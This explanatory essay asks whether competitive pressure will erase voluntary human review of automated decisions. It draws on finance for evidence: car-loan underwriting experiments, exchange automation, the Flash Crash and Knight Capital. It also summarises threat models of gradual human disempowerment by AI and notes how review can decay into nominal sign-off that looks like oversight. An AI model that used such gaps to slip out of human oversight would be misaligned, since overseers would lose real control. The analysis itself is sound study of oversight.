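# How far finance's competitive automation predicts the fate of voluntary human review under AI

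## What the finance comparison claims and how to test it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a machine's proposal, or decides with the machine's advice, before the decision affects a borrower, patient, defendant or military target. Many organisations pay for this review though no law requires it, but it is unclear how long they will continue as artificial intelligence (AI) gets better and cheaper. Finance is the natural place to look for a precedent because machines have already replaced many human decision-makers there.

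For most of the twentieth century, traders dealt in shares face to face on exchange floors, and loan underwriters read each application and decided whom to lend to and on what terms. Then computers began to match buyers with sellers faster and more cheaply than floor traders could, and lenders began to sort borrowers by statistical scores for a fraction of what it cost to have a person read each file. Many traders and underwriters lost their work because firms that did without them could offer better prices or quicker answers, not because any law required it.

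The prediction that the same thing will happen to radiologists, judges, benefits officers and drone operators is a claim about competition. It has several parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

### What counts as human review

Voluntary human review is review that an organisation chooses to do and could stop at any time. For example, a bank might have loan officers reread the software's refusals because it thinks the officers catch mistakes or because customers like the practice.

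Mandated human review is review that a law, a regulation or a binding professional rule requires. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of how the law treats people who work alongside algorithms, gives the example of a Colorado statute on facial recognition. When a Colorado government agency uses the technology for decisions with legal effects on someone, a trained person with the authority to alter the decision must review it.

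In nominal review, a person formally approves decisions but has too little time, information or authority to change them. European data-protection guidelines class a decision as purely automated when an official routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge with almost no time to react.

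Voluntary and mandated review can both decay into nominal review, and the decay is hard to spot from outside because the same person stays in the job. Part of the problem is how legislators write the rules. The European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, but a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology argues that it doesn't ensure they have the attention or technical understanding to do so. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points to a cause that better drafting wouldn't fix: as a system becomes more capable, its overseer needs to know more but gets less chance to practise the task. Counting the remaining human reviewers can therefore badly overstate how much they decide.

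### The chain from a better machine to a missing human

Competitive displacement is the disappearance of human deciders because organisations that drop them gain customers, capital or territory from those that don't. It needs four things to happen:

1. The machine decides better than the person, or about as well for less money.
2. Some metric shows this, clearly enough and soon enough for people to act on it.
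3. Customers or capital move to the organisations that use the machine.
4. Organisations that keep their human deciders shrink, or copy their rivals to avoid shrinking.

On the finance comparison, human review could disappear without anyone wanting it to. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms can't maximise profit because they can't foresee which of many possible outcomes a choice will have, and that economics could do without the assumption that they do. Firms that realise profits survive and those that make losses are eliminated, whatever their owners intended, so a firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors. In his example, wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. The economist still expects the industry to end up with less labour per unit of capital, because firms that already used less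 labour have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. Similarly, every bank president could sincerely promise to keep loan officers, and the industry could still lose most of them. More than fifty years later, *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with Alchian's passage on realised profits and contrasts it with the usual models, in which firms know their technology and prices perfectly.

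Survival alone is weak evidence that a firm's method is better, though. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A lender that dropped its underwriters and has done well for five years may have a better method, or it may have been lucky. We can't tell which without knowing how many lenders tried the same thing and failed.

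Some other fields differ from finance because their outcomes are too ambiguous to measure performance reliably. Alchian noted that nobody can learn by trial and error unless each trial counts clearly as a success or a failure. A share trade meets that condition within seconds or days. A prison sentence may never meet it, since people disagree about what the sentence was for. This ambiguity protects judges from arguments about quality but not about price, because a court system that can't tell whether judges or software sentence better still knows exactly what it spends on judges.

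Feedback delay, the time between a decision and reliable evidence of whether it was right, has a similarly lopsided effect. The saving from dropping a reviewer appears in this year's accounts, but the extra mistakes appear later, possibly after the manager who made the cut has left. Investors who compare this year's accounts will therefore favour the firm that made the cut, even if its machine is worse than the people it replaced. Slow feedback, often cited as a reason to expect human deciders to last, may be a better reason to expect competition to select badly.

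Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press it to change, which he called voice. Managers notice exit because it reduces revenue. A defendant in a criminal court or a claimant of a state benefit cannot go elsewhere and must rely on voice, through an appeal, a lawsuit or a vote. Because nobody can leave for a cheaper court or one with human deciders, a court is protected from competition whether it keeps its human deciders or drops them. Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its most effective critics. If patients who insist on a human doctor can buy one elsewhere, those who stay will find it harder to get their complaints heard.

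Where rivalry is weak, the holdouts have no reason to shrink. A country has one tax authority, so no competitor will take over its taxpayers if its auditors are slow.

Customers who want a human involved can reverse the flow of business, moving it from firms that automate to firms that keep a human. Some people will accept a decision because of who made it and how, regardless of whether it was correct, which is usually called legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues list several jobs that a human can do besides catching errors, including treating people with dignity, giving reasons and answering for the result. They add that where a human presence protects an organisation's reputation, markets and social norms may keep the human there without legal intervention.

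### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even when an outcome is clear and arrives quickly, it can be missing for exactly the cases that matter. A lender, for example, finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. A human underwriter approves 60, and 6 of them default, a rate of 10%. A machine given the same files would also approve 60, including 50 of the underwriter's picks and 10 applicants the underwriter refused. The lender's records show that 3 of the shared 50 defaulted, but they contain nothing about how the machine's other 10 picks would have done, since those people never got a loan. If all 10 would have repaid, the machine's default rate is 3 in 60, or 5%. If all 10 would have defaulted, it is 13 in 60, or about 22%. The data are therefore consistent with the machine having anywhere from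 half to more than double the underwriter's default rate.

Share trading hardly has this problem, because a trader who passes up a share can look up its price the next day. Lending does have it, but a lender can randomly assign applications to the machine or a person, as an experiment in car lending did. A court can't reasonably release people at random to see who reoffends.

### A model of the speed

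A simple model helps show how fast voluntary review would disappear if the whole chain held. Its numbers are chosen for illustration rather than estimated, so the result is not a forecast.

Let p be the share of the market held by organisations that keep human review, so that the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose the organisations without review grow faster, by a constant amount s a year. Then the odds shrink by the same proportion every year, and their logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by s a year. Call s the selection strength, and let it depend on three things:

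s = r(g − v)

Here g is the gain from dropping human review, as a percentage of revenue. The benefit of keeping it is v, also as a percentage of revenue, and includes the higher prices customers will pay, the smaller damages courts will award and the lower premiums insurers will charge when a human reviews the work. The parameter r measures how strongly growth responds to the difference between g and v. With r = 5, an advantage of one percentage point makes an organisation grow five percentage points a year faster.

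For review to fall from 90% of the market to 10%, the odds must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the fall takes about 4.4/s years. If dropping review gains 6%, a human is worth 2% and r is 5, then s = 5 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 0.2, and the fall takes about 22 years.

| Case | g | v | r | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6% | 2% | 5 | 0.20 | 90% to 10% in about 22 years |
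| Smaller gain | 3% | 2% | 5 | 0.05 | 90% to 10% in about 88 years |
| Weaker rivalry | 6% | 2% | 1 | 0.04 | 90% to 10% in about 110 years |
| Stronger demand for a human | 6% | 8% | 5 | −0.10 | Review spreads: 10% to 90% in about 44 years |

The prediction depends on the gap between g and v, and small changes in either can change the predicted timing by decades. Halving the gain in the worked example makes the fall take four times as long. If v is greater than g, review spreads even if no law requires it. If r is zero, as it roughly is for an agency without competitors, review neither falls nor spreads, whatever the value of g.

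The fall also starts slowly. In the worked example, review still has 88% of the market after one year and 77% after five, and it falls below half in year eleven. An observer who saw only the first year's two-point drop might reasonably call the practice stable.

The model omits much that matters in real cases, including imitation, where organisations copy a rival's practice before they have lost anything to it. Alchian expected imitation to be common, partly because managers often lack a clear criterion for a decision, must consider too many factors at once, and can copy others to avoid making a choice that would be inexcusable if it went wrong. These reasons apply most strongly where outcomes are hard to judge, so imitation may be strongest in the fields where competitive displacement is weakest. A hospital or a ministry could drop its reviewers because others had, even if nobody had evidence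 that the machine was better. The two processes can look the same on a chart of market shares, but they differ in the order of events. Under competitive displacement, holdouts lose customers, capital or territory before they give up review or go under, whereas under imitation they give up review while their business is still sound.

The model also omits budget pressure. A ministry with no rivals can dismiss its reviewers within a year because the treasury cut its funds, without any change in market share. The model also leaves out changes in the law, which can move p to 100% or zero on the day a statute takes effect.

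Last, the model treats review as something an organisation either has or lacks. The worked example could also include a firm that keeps a person only to sign, at an assumed cost of one point of revenue, compared with six for real review. If customers and courts can't tell the difference, this firm saves five points and still collects the two that a human is worth, which puts it seven points up. A firm with no human is six points up, and a firm that reviews properly is up only two. If v rises to 8%, the case in which review was supposed to spread, proper review yields eight points and the empty signature yields thirteen. A higher v therefore also makes faking review more profitable, as long as people can't observe the reviewer at work.

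### Competition or law

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest case that competition will erode human oversight. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because they can't run without human labour and thought. Once AI can supply both, the paper predicts, firms that insist on strict oversight will fall behind firms that hand over control and eventually be displaced by them. It predicts the same for countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation.

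Kulveit and colleagues also describe motives for governments to automate that, unlike the mechanism in finance, don't depend on competition. Automated administrators may cost less in the long run, and if the state really controls them, they don't take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse an order on principle. If they are right, a government monopoly doesn't protect human reviewers either.

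*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same decline in more detail. In its account, people surrender authority without intending to, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save some time or money. Eventually AI-managed operations set a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. In the model's terms, g rises as p falls, meaning that waiting for a human becomes a greater disadvantage as fewer competitors do it. Such a decline would speed up in its later stages and be hard to reverse.

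These arguments rest on incentives, not measurements, and neither work shows that oversight has already disappeared in the fields that matter most. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people have so far delegated only a small share of economic choices, including some in trading.

Crootof and colleagues complicate the finance comparison by treating the lack of a human-review requirement as a policy choice. Algorithms complete the vast majority of stock trades, some in millionths of a second, and a person in the loop would ruin a high-speed trading firm's performance. But firms could leave people out only because the American securities regulator didn't require human approval of every trade, though it could have. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about YouTube, which removed more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about 5.7 million of them through automated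 flagging. American law lets platforms take down legal content without liability and doesn't require a person to review it first.

Elsewhere the law holds humans in place, and often it does so by accident. American software that merely advises a health professional can escape the approval process for medical devices, so a developer has reason to keep a professional in the picture. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a hospital alert system from Duke University, worked with regulators to make sure that it qualified. Liability has a similar pull, since a company may prefer that a doctor or a driver absorb the blame. So does the American law of due process, under which people have successfully challenged government decisions that came straight from an algorithm. Review of this kind is voluntary in form, but the law supplies much of the v that pays for it, and would take it away again if the rules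 changed. None of these incentives requires the human to be any good. (The three authors take no joint position on whether humans should stay in the loop, partly because, they say, they generally can't agree with each other.)

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition also puts pressure on laws requiring human review, because companies that grow rich by replacing people will spend some of the money on changing the law and public opinion. The main dispute is whether such a requirement can survive that pressure. If a legislature repeals the requirement after the organisations it covers have lost business to others outside it, that would support their argument. If the requirement stands for years while those organisations keep losing business, and reviewers still have the time and authority to overrule the machine, that would count against it.

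## Car loans: machine underwriting and the lenders that kept people

The finance precedent depends first on the machine deciding better than the person, or about as well for less money. Researchers have tested this most directly in American car lending, where one large lender randomly assigned each application to a machine or an underwriter. The machine's loans made more money. Yet years later, many of the country's biggest car lenders still had people reading applications, although some rivals had almost entirely stopped.

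### From the dealership to a decision

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a study of how car lenders use people and software, reports that about 90% of American car loans start at the dealership. Once the buyer has picked a car and agreed on a price, the dealer's finance agent sends an application to several lenders at once. The application includes the buyer's income, housing costs and Social Security number, details of the car and the proposed loan terms.

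Each lender pulls a credit report, which usually includes a FICO score, a three-digit summary of how reliably someone has repaid debts. The lender also calculates its own score. It uses these scores, along with the size and structure of the loan, to place the applicant in a pricing tier.

Software then approves applicants with clean credit records, stable finances and a modest loan relative to the car's value, and refuses those with bad records, heavy debts or a relatively large loan. The rest go to a credit analyst, either because some figure falls outside the limits for automatic approval or because details in the file conflict, as when a Social Security number and an address don't match.

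The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation and judges the file independently, using the lender's guidelines. An analyst can call the dealer to clear up a discrepancy, or approve the loan on condition that the buyer puts more money down or picks a cheaper car. Analysts also look for details such as an income that seems too high for the stated occupation, or a credit score still lowered by an old bankruptcy from which the borrower has recovered. This is real review, but it covers only mid-range applications, and those the software refuses automatically never reach an analyst.

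### A lender that let chance decide

In 2013 a large, decades-old lender launched a system that could decide applications without an underwriter. It kept its underwriters and sent each application to the machine or to a person with equal probability. It assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the underwriters' loans.

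Both figures are relative. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The underwriters' default rate was roughly 23.5%, and the machine's was 1.6 points lower. The loans went to risky borrowers at an average interest rate of about 19%.

Part of the extra profit came from the machine's higher interest rates, which averaged 0.44 points more and were no improvement for borrowers. But defaults fell, even though higher rates should, if anything, raise them. The machine must also have been better at predicting who would repay, or at setting terms that borrowers could meet.

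The machine was a simple equation. In the online appendix, Jansen and colleagues explain that its coefficients came from a regression, a standard method for estimating how each risk factor relates to default. The underwriters worked from guidelines that turned credit scores, incomes and other factors into a risk tier, and everyone in a tier got the same rate. So the experiment may partly have compared an equation with a table. An underwriter who could see the equation's result might have done better than either, but the lender didn't try that.

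### Complexity and commission

Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but as complexity rose, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. People who defend underwriters usually expect the opposite, that they will do best on the awkward files. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off predictions of default tended to be for similar loans. In conference slides from 2021, they put the machine's profit advantage at about 4.2 points for borrowers with both below-median credit scores and above-median debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for everyone else. Their explanation is that a person can't weigh so many variables at once.

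Another explanation is pay. Indarte (2021), a Wharton economist who commented on the paper at a conference, noted that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Because several lenders bid for each loan, the per-contract pay gave underwriters a reason to offer low rates to risky borrowers.

The effect shows up at a cutoff in the lender's rules. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed a special exception and had to pay a higher rate. The underwriters' loans bunched just below 125%. On those loans, the underwriters undercut the machine's interest rates by more than usual, and their borrowers were more likely to have been bankrupt. Three years later, the machine's loans just below the cutoff had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

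Indarte pointed out that the two explanations are hard to separate. If complicated loans are also easier to manipulate, poor results on them could come from the pay scheme rather than human cognitive limits. She suggested checking whether the underwriters beat the machine at maximising their own pay. If they did, the lender could have fixed some of the problem by keeping the underwriters and changing their commission.

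The experiment shows that an equation beat these underwriters, working under these guidelines and this commission, which does not prove that machines have better judgement. This limit may not matter much for predicting displacement, because lenders compete with the staff and pay schemes they actually have.

### The lenders that kept people

If the result held across the industry, human underwriters should be disappearing. Khoei could check this because American lenders that bundle car loans into publicly sold securities must report monthly on every loan, including whether a person or a machine underwrote it.

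| Practice | Lenders in Khoei's data |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely automated | Capital One, CarMax, Exeter Finance, Ford Credit, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial, World Omni |
| Mixed | Ally, American Honda Finance, BMW Financial Services, GM Financial, Nissan Finance, Santander, Toyota Financial Services, Volkswagen Financial Services |
| Entirely manual | Fifth Third Bank |

Even similar lenders differ in how much they automate. Nissan's lending arm underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, while General Motors' relied far more on software. The industry also wasn't clearly moving towards full automation, since the share of loans that went through automated systems hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. This counts somewhat against the idea that competition displaces human review, but doesn't refute it, because these figures describe how lenders work and not how many customers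 they win. Business could be drifting slowly towards the automated lenders while each lender's own practice stays the same.

Khoei gives some ordinary reasons for keeping human underwriters. Carmakers' lending arms work closely with dealers, who pass on information about buyers. These lenders also often sell the loan with insurance and servicing, in a package that is hard to reduce to a formula. But Khoei's main hypothesis is that human underwriters protect a lender when the past no longer predicts the future.

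Lenders had acted on that idea before, during the mortgage crisis of the late 2000s. WardsAuto, a trade publication, reported then that some car lenders were switching off automatic approvals after heavy losses. "The biggest cost of automation is the losses," said an executive at the bank BB&T. At Citizens Auto Finance, people were again making 99% of approval decisions. The software couldn't detect overstated incomes or "straw deals", in which one person's good credit gets a loan for someone else, and lenders complained of both. *Technology Helps, But Automated Loan OKs Lose Favor* (Finlay, 2010) found lenders still wary of automatic approvals.

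The lenders that brought people back still kept the automatic refusals. A bad approval eventually appears in the accounts as a loss, but after a bad refusal the lender never hears from the good customer it turned away. Lenders restored human review where they could see the machine's mistakes, although it may have made more of them in refusals.

The credit manager at Citizens said that automatic approvals would return once the firm had sorted out some glitches, and at some lenders they evidently did. Chase once told the trade press that it didn't use automated decision-making, according to Auto Finance News. By 2026 it was deciding about 80% of applications within minutes, up from 60% a few years earlier, as Harris reported in *Chase Auto eyes automated booking, AI improvements*. (A decision within minutes could still involve a person, but not for long.)

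At least one lender outside the car business automated its lending decisions and later brought people back. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to their slides, people alone made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI alone made them from 2021, and from mid-2023 loan officers made the final decision with the AI's help.

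### What the pandemic did to automated loans

Khoei used COVID-19 to test whether underwriters are worth more in a crisis. Comparing machine and human loans directly would be misleading, because lenders that use both give the easy applications to software and the doubtful ones to people. So Khoei looked for credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumps. It rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720 at Nissan, and by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700 at Volkswagen. A Nissan borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, but is more likely to get a human underwriter. Khoei compared about 180,000 loans on either side of these cutoffs, before and after the pandemic began.

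Before it, there was no clear difference in defaults. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36.

These estimates are startlingly large, given that only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. They come out so large because of how the method works. Crossing a line changes the underwriter for only a few borrowers, so the method divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation:

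effect of automation = jump in default rate ÷ jump in share automated

If automation rises by 8 points at the cutoff and defaults rise by 1 point, the implied effect is 1/0.08, or 12.5 points. Dividing by 0.08 also multiplies any error in the estimated rise in defaults by 12.5, so the direction of Khoei's result is more believable than its size.

The differences are smaller in a broader comparison. After the pandemic began, default rates at fully automated lenders rose relative to those at mixed lenders, by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.6 points at 36 months. The gap was widest among borrowers with low credit scores. This comparison covers many more people than the one around the cut-offs, but the two groups of lenders may differ in other ways that affected defaults during the pandemic.

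Khoei's explanation is that government payments and pauses on debt collection raised credit scores, making many borrowers look safer than they were. Underwriters seem to have recognized this and approved smaller, shorter loans, while the software's decisions changed little because nobody could retrain it until new repayment records came in. Khoei infers this from the loan terms and didn't observe the underwriters at work. Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to manual ones, and the higher rates may have caused some of the defaults. Khoei adds that lenders generally needed approval from the federal consumer finance regulator to make major changes to their rules, but cites no source for this.

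Machine underwriting's disadvantage shrank over the three years after the pandemic began, as one would expect if lenders were updating their models with new data.

Khoei's study is a working paper, and its most careful comparison covers new-car loans from two lenders to borrowers with fairly high credit scores (722 on average). Jansen and colleagues had found little difference between people and machines for low-risk borrowers, so the two studies agree about normal times where they overlap. Both studies also found the largest effects among risky borrowers. The machine made the most extra money on them in the experiment, but automated lenders' results also deteriorated most on them in the pandemic.

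### Underwriters as insurance

On this view, a lender keeps underwriters as insurance against the failure of its model. The lender pays them every year, and their work in the rare years when the model fails justifies the expense.

By a rough calculation, underwriters pay for themselves even on safe loans if crises make up more than about one year in nine. Suppose a lender makes safe loans of $30,000, on which people and machines do equally well in normal times, and an underwriter costs $41 a loan, the commission in the experiment. That is about 0.14 cents per dollar lent. Suppose also that loans made in a crisis year default 2.6 percentage points more often without underwriters, as they did at fully automated lenders, and that each default loses half the money. Underwriters then save 1.3 cents per dollar lent in a crisis year, about nine times their cost.

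The calculation is very different for a lender like the one in the experiment, where keeping people meant giving up 2.7 cents of profit per dollar in every normal year. If underwriters saved the same amount in a crisis, about two years in three would have to be crisis years for the lender to break even by keeping them. If they saved twice as much, it would still need a crisis every other year.

These figures come from different lenders, the loss per default is an assumption, and $41 understates what an underwriter costs. Still, the figures suggest that the insurance makes more sense for safe borrowers than for risky ones. Real lenders don't seem to follow this logic. In Khoei's data, the fully automated lenders had the safer customers, with an average credit score of 757 before the pandemic, compared with 735 at the mixed lenders. Insurance is therefore at best part of the reason some lenders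 still use human underwriters.

A lender also can't quickly add human underwriters once a crisis has started. When the pandemic came, lenders moved some loans from software to people, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Their existing underwriters were already busy. New ones were hard to find and took a long time to train, and even experienced hires had to learn the lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Fully automated lenders had no underwriting department to send the loans to.

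The protection that human underwriters provide in a crisis depends on how many a lender employed in the good years, when they looked like a needless expense. Lenders that cut them don't see the harm until the next crisis, so the feedback delay is especially long.

The value of the insurance may also be falling. The models that failed in 2020 learned from repayment records, which arrive months late. A current AI system could read about layoffs on the day a company announces them and tighten loan terms that week. Only the next crisis can test whether it would do so as well as an experienced underwriter.

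### Letting people adjust the model

Jansen and colleagues compared a person with a machine, but a lender can also let a person correct the machine. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All of them subscribed to a service called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. (Costello sat on an advisory board for the service.)

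At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and didn't lend more overall.

Late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The whole improvement came from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The suppliers' judgement added nothing for private companies that had a social media account. It made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing to serve, although suppliers with the slider also saw a much bigger rise in orders. They may have knowingly accepted some late payers to win sales, which the model did not count as part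 of success.

The follow-up lasted only two months, and the study counted bills up to 30 days late as defaults, so the result is little evidence about serious losses. It does suggest that people are useful when they know something that isn't in the file. A supplier deals with the same customer month after month, while a car lender's underwriter sees a stranger's application once and perhaps talks to the dealer, who wants the sale to go through. As models take in more data, less is left out of the file. In this experiment, people had no advantage over the model in judging companies that had even a social media account.

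### Was the clean metric found or built?

Lenders can take years to learn whether a car loan was a good decision, even though the borrower either makes the fixed payments on schedule or doesn't. Loans in Khoei's data run for 68 months on average, and in the experiment the monthly risk of default rose for about two years before it began to fall. Just below the 125% line, where the machine eventually had a large advantage, there was no reliable difference in defaults after 12 or 18 months. A difference emerged at 24 months and had nearly doubled by 36. A manager who checked after a year would therefore have concluded that the machine was no better at avoiding bad loans there.

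When Jansen and colleagues measured profit, fewer than one loan in seven was old enough to have run its full original term. Many others had ended early through default or repayment, but about two in five were still running, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict the remaining payments. Given one borrower who will default and one who won't, the model identifies the defaulter about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The machine's overall advantage of 2.7 points therefore rests partly on forecasts, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because the advantage was 2.5 points on the oldest loans, which needed no forecast.

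The lender made 140,000 loans from two million applications, so about 93% of applications left no repayment record with it. It refused some applicants and lost others to rival bids. Indarte noted that ideal data would include the rejected applicants. Because the lottery assigned applications from the same pool to the machine and the underwriters, it is fair to compare their loans, but the comparison can't show how many good borrowers either turned away.

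Lenders try to fill this gap, the selective labels problem, with reject inference, a family of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In the simplest version, a lender fits a model to the loans it made, predicts outcomes for the people it refused and adds these predictions to its data as if they were real outcomes. This adds no new evidence, and it assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded details, which is wrong if an underwriter refused them because of something the file doesn't record.

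Some lenders correct for this by assuming that refused applicants would default more often by some factor. If accepted applicants with a certain score default 10% of the time, the lender might assume 15% for the refused ones. It can't determine from its own records whether the right figure is 12% or 30%. It can also check later whether the people it refused got a similar loan elsewhere and repaid it. This provides actual outcomes, but only for people another lender accepted.

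A lender can instead make test loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many default. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, then picks 100 of them at random and lends each $20,000. If 30 default and the lender loses half the money on each of those loans, the test costs $300,000, less whatever interest the other 70 pay. The lender learns that the default rate among the people it refuses is probably between 21% and 39%. It would need four times as many loans to halve that range.

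Underwriters are inconsistent and sometimes approve people whom a colleague would have refused, which gives the lender a little evidence about whether such people repay, even without test loans. A fully automated lender with a fixed cut-off and no test loans learns nothing new about applicants below the cut-off.

Finance started with part of its clean metric, since loans come with amounts and due dates, but it had to build the rest. Following borrowers from one lender to the next required credit bureaus. Khoei needed a disclosure rule to tell machine loans from human ones, and a fair comparison of the two required a lender willing to choose between machine and human underwriting at random for years.

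The experiment's headline figure is profit, which includes the higher interest that borrowers paid, so borrowers would judge the results differently. Lenders could choose profit as the measure because their own money was at stake. Bail judges face the same problem of missing outcomes, since they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But bail has no owner who can decide which outcome counts.

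## Share trading: from floor traders to AI agents

A car lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, but a share dealer knows by the end of the day whether the day's trading made money. Share trading therefore fits the finance comparison better than lending does, and machines took over more of it. The people they replaced were mostly market makers, who quoted the prices at which they would buy and sell, and execution traders, who carried out customers' orders. Deciding which shares to own is separate work, and many funds still give it to people.

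### Prices that change too fast to approve

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, hoping to do both many times a day and keep the one-cent difference. Then bad news arrives and the share is worth only $9.95. Until the market maker withdraws its offer, faster traders will sell to it at $10.00, and it loses five cents on every share it buys. A computer can withdraw the offer in less than a millisecond, while a person needs a few hundred milliseconds just to react to a change on a screen. If a person had to approve every new price, the firm would do much of its trading at prices that were already wrong, and the losses would ruin the business even if the reviewer worked for free.

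Customers also leave a dealer instantly, because brokers use software to send each order to a market showing the best price. A dealer whose price is a cent worse, or a second late, loses the order.

The firm can also tell quickly whether a program works. Suppose a program gains 0.1 cents a share on an average trade, but any single trade typically swings 5 cents either way. A rough rule for how many independent trades it takes to distinguish skill from luck is:

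trades needed = (2 × typical swing ÷ average gain)²

Here that is (2 × 5 ÷ 0.1)², or 10,000 trades, which a busy program can make in a day.

Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading American shares on behalf of large clients had 600 traders in 2000 and two in 2017, Nanette Byrnes reported in MIT Technology Review. By then, software did the rest of the work, supported by 200 engineers. These figures cover one desk at one bank and start at the height of the dot-com boom, but the end of the boom alone doesn't explain so large a drop.

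### How much of this was competition?

The New York Stock Exchange kept people in charge of trading longer than its rivals. Until late 2006, specialists on its floor handled much of the trading by hand. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to a 2010 review of market structure by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

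In the model's terms, the odds fell from about 3.8 to about 0.34 in under five years, which gives a selection strength of roughly 0.5 a year. That is two and a half times the 0.2 in the worked example, and fast enough to take a practice from 90% of a market to 10% in about nine years. The estimate is crude, because the exchange kept losing business after it began automating its own quotes in October 2006, so its use of human specialists can't account for the whole fall.

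Rule changes in those years also hurt human dealers. In 2001 American markets finished replacing price steps of a sixteenth of a dollar with one-cent steps, which cut the margin dealers could earn on each trade. Other markets trading the exchange's shares had been required to respect a better price on its floor, even if that meant waiting for a person there to respond. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which protected a quote only if a computer could trade against it immediately. The exchange could keep its specialists, but its rivals no longer had to wait for them.

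The New York exchange kept most of its business while the old rule protected it, and lost most of it after the rule changed. Competition was strong enough to displace people within a few years, but the rule had held it back, even in a market where seconds mattered.

### Limits, monitors and off switches

People still control automated trading, but mostly by setting limits before it starts. A firm might decide that a program can hold no more than $2 million of any one share, can't bid more than 5% above the last price and must stop if it loses $500,000 in a day. Software then checks every order against those limits. People watch the program's positions while it trades and can switch it off. One limit may apply to a million orders, most of which nobody looks at.

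Two failures exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. The first was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, reconstructed in a joint report that September. Markets were already falling on the afternoon of the crash when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

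Other computers bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

In the worst few minutes, the main share indices fell by a further 5% or 6%. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could work out what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, few buyers were left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels shortly before, some at a penny or less. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with the volume and had to concentrate on a few securities.

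The futures exchange's own software stopped the fall in futures by halting trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover.

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, began inside the firm. According to the SEC's 2013 order against it, Knight installed new order-routing code on seven of its eight servers before the morning of 1 August 2012, but a technician missed the eighth. On that server, the new orders triggered a disused function that did not track whether they had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

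In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and needed outside investors to rescue it.

Knight had people who could have intervened. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its tool for tracking positions relied on people noticing a problem on the screen. When staff tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.

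### What firms chose and what regulators imposed

| Control | Voluntary version | Imposed version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Firms set limits and decided how strictly to enforce them | Since 2011, American brokers with direct market access must block orders that exceed preset financial limits |
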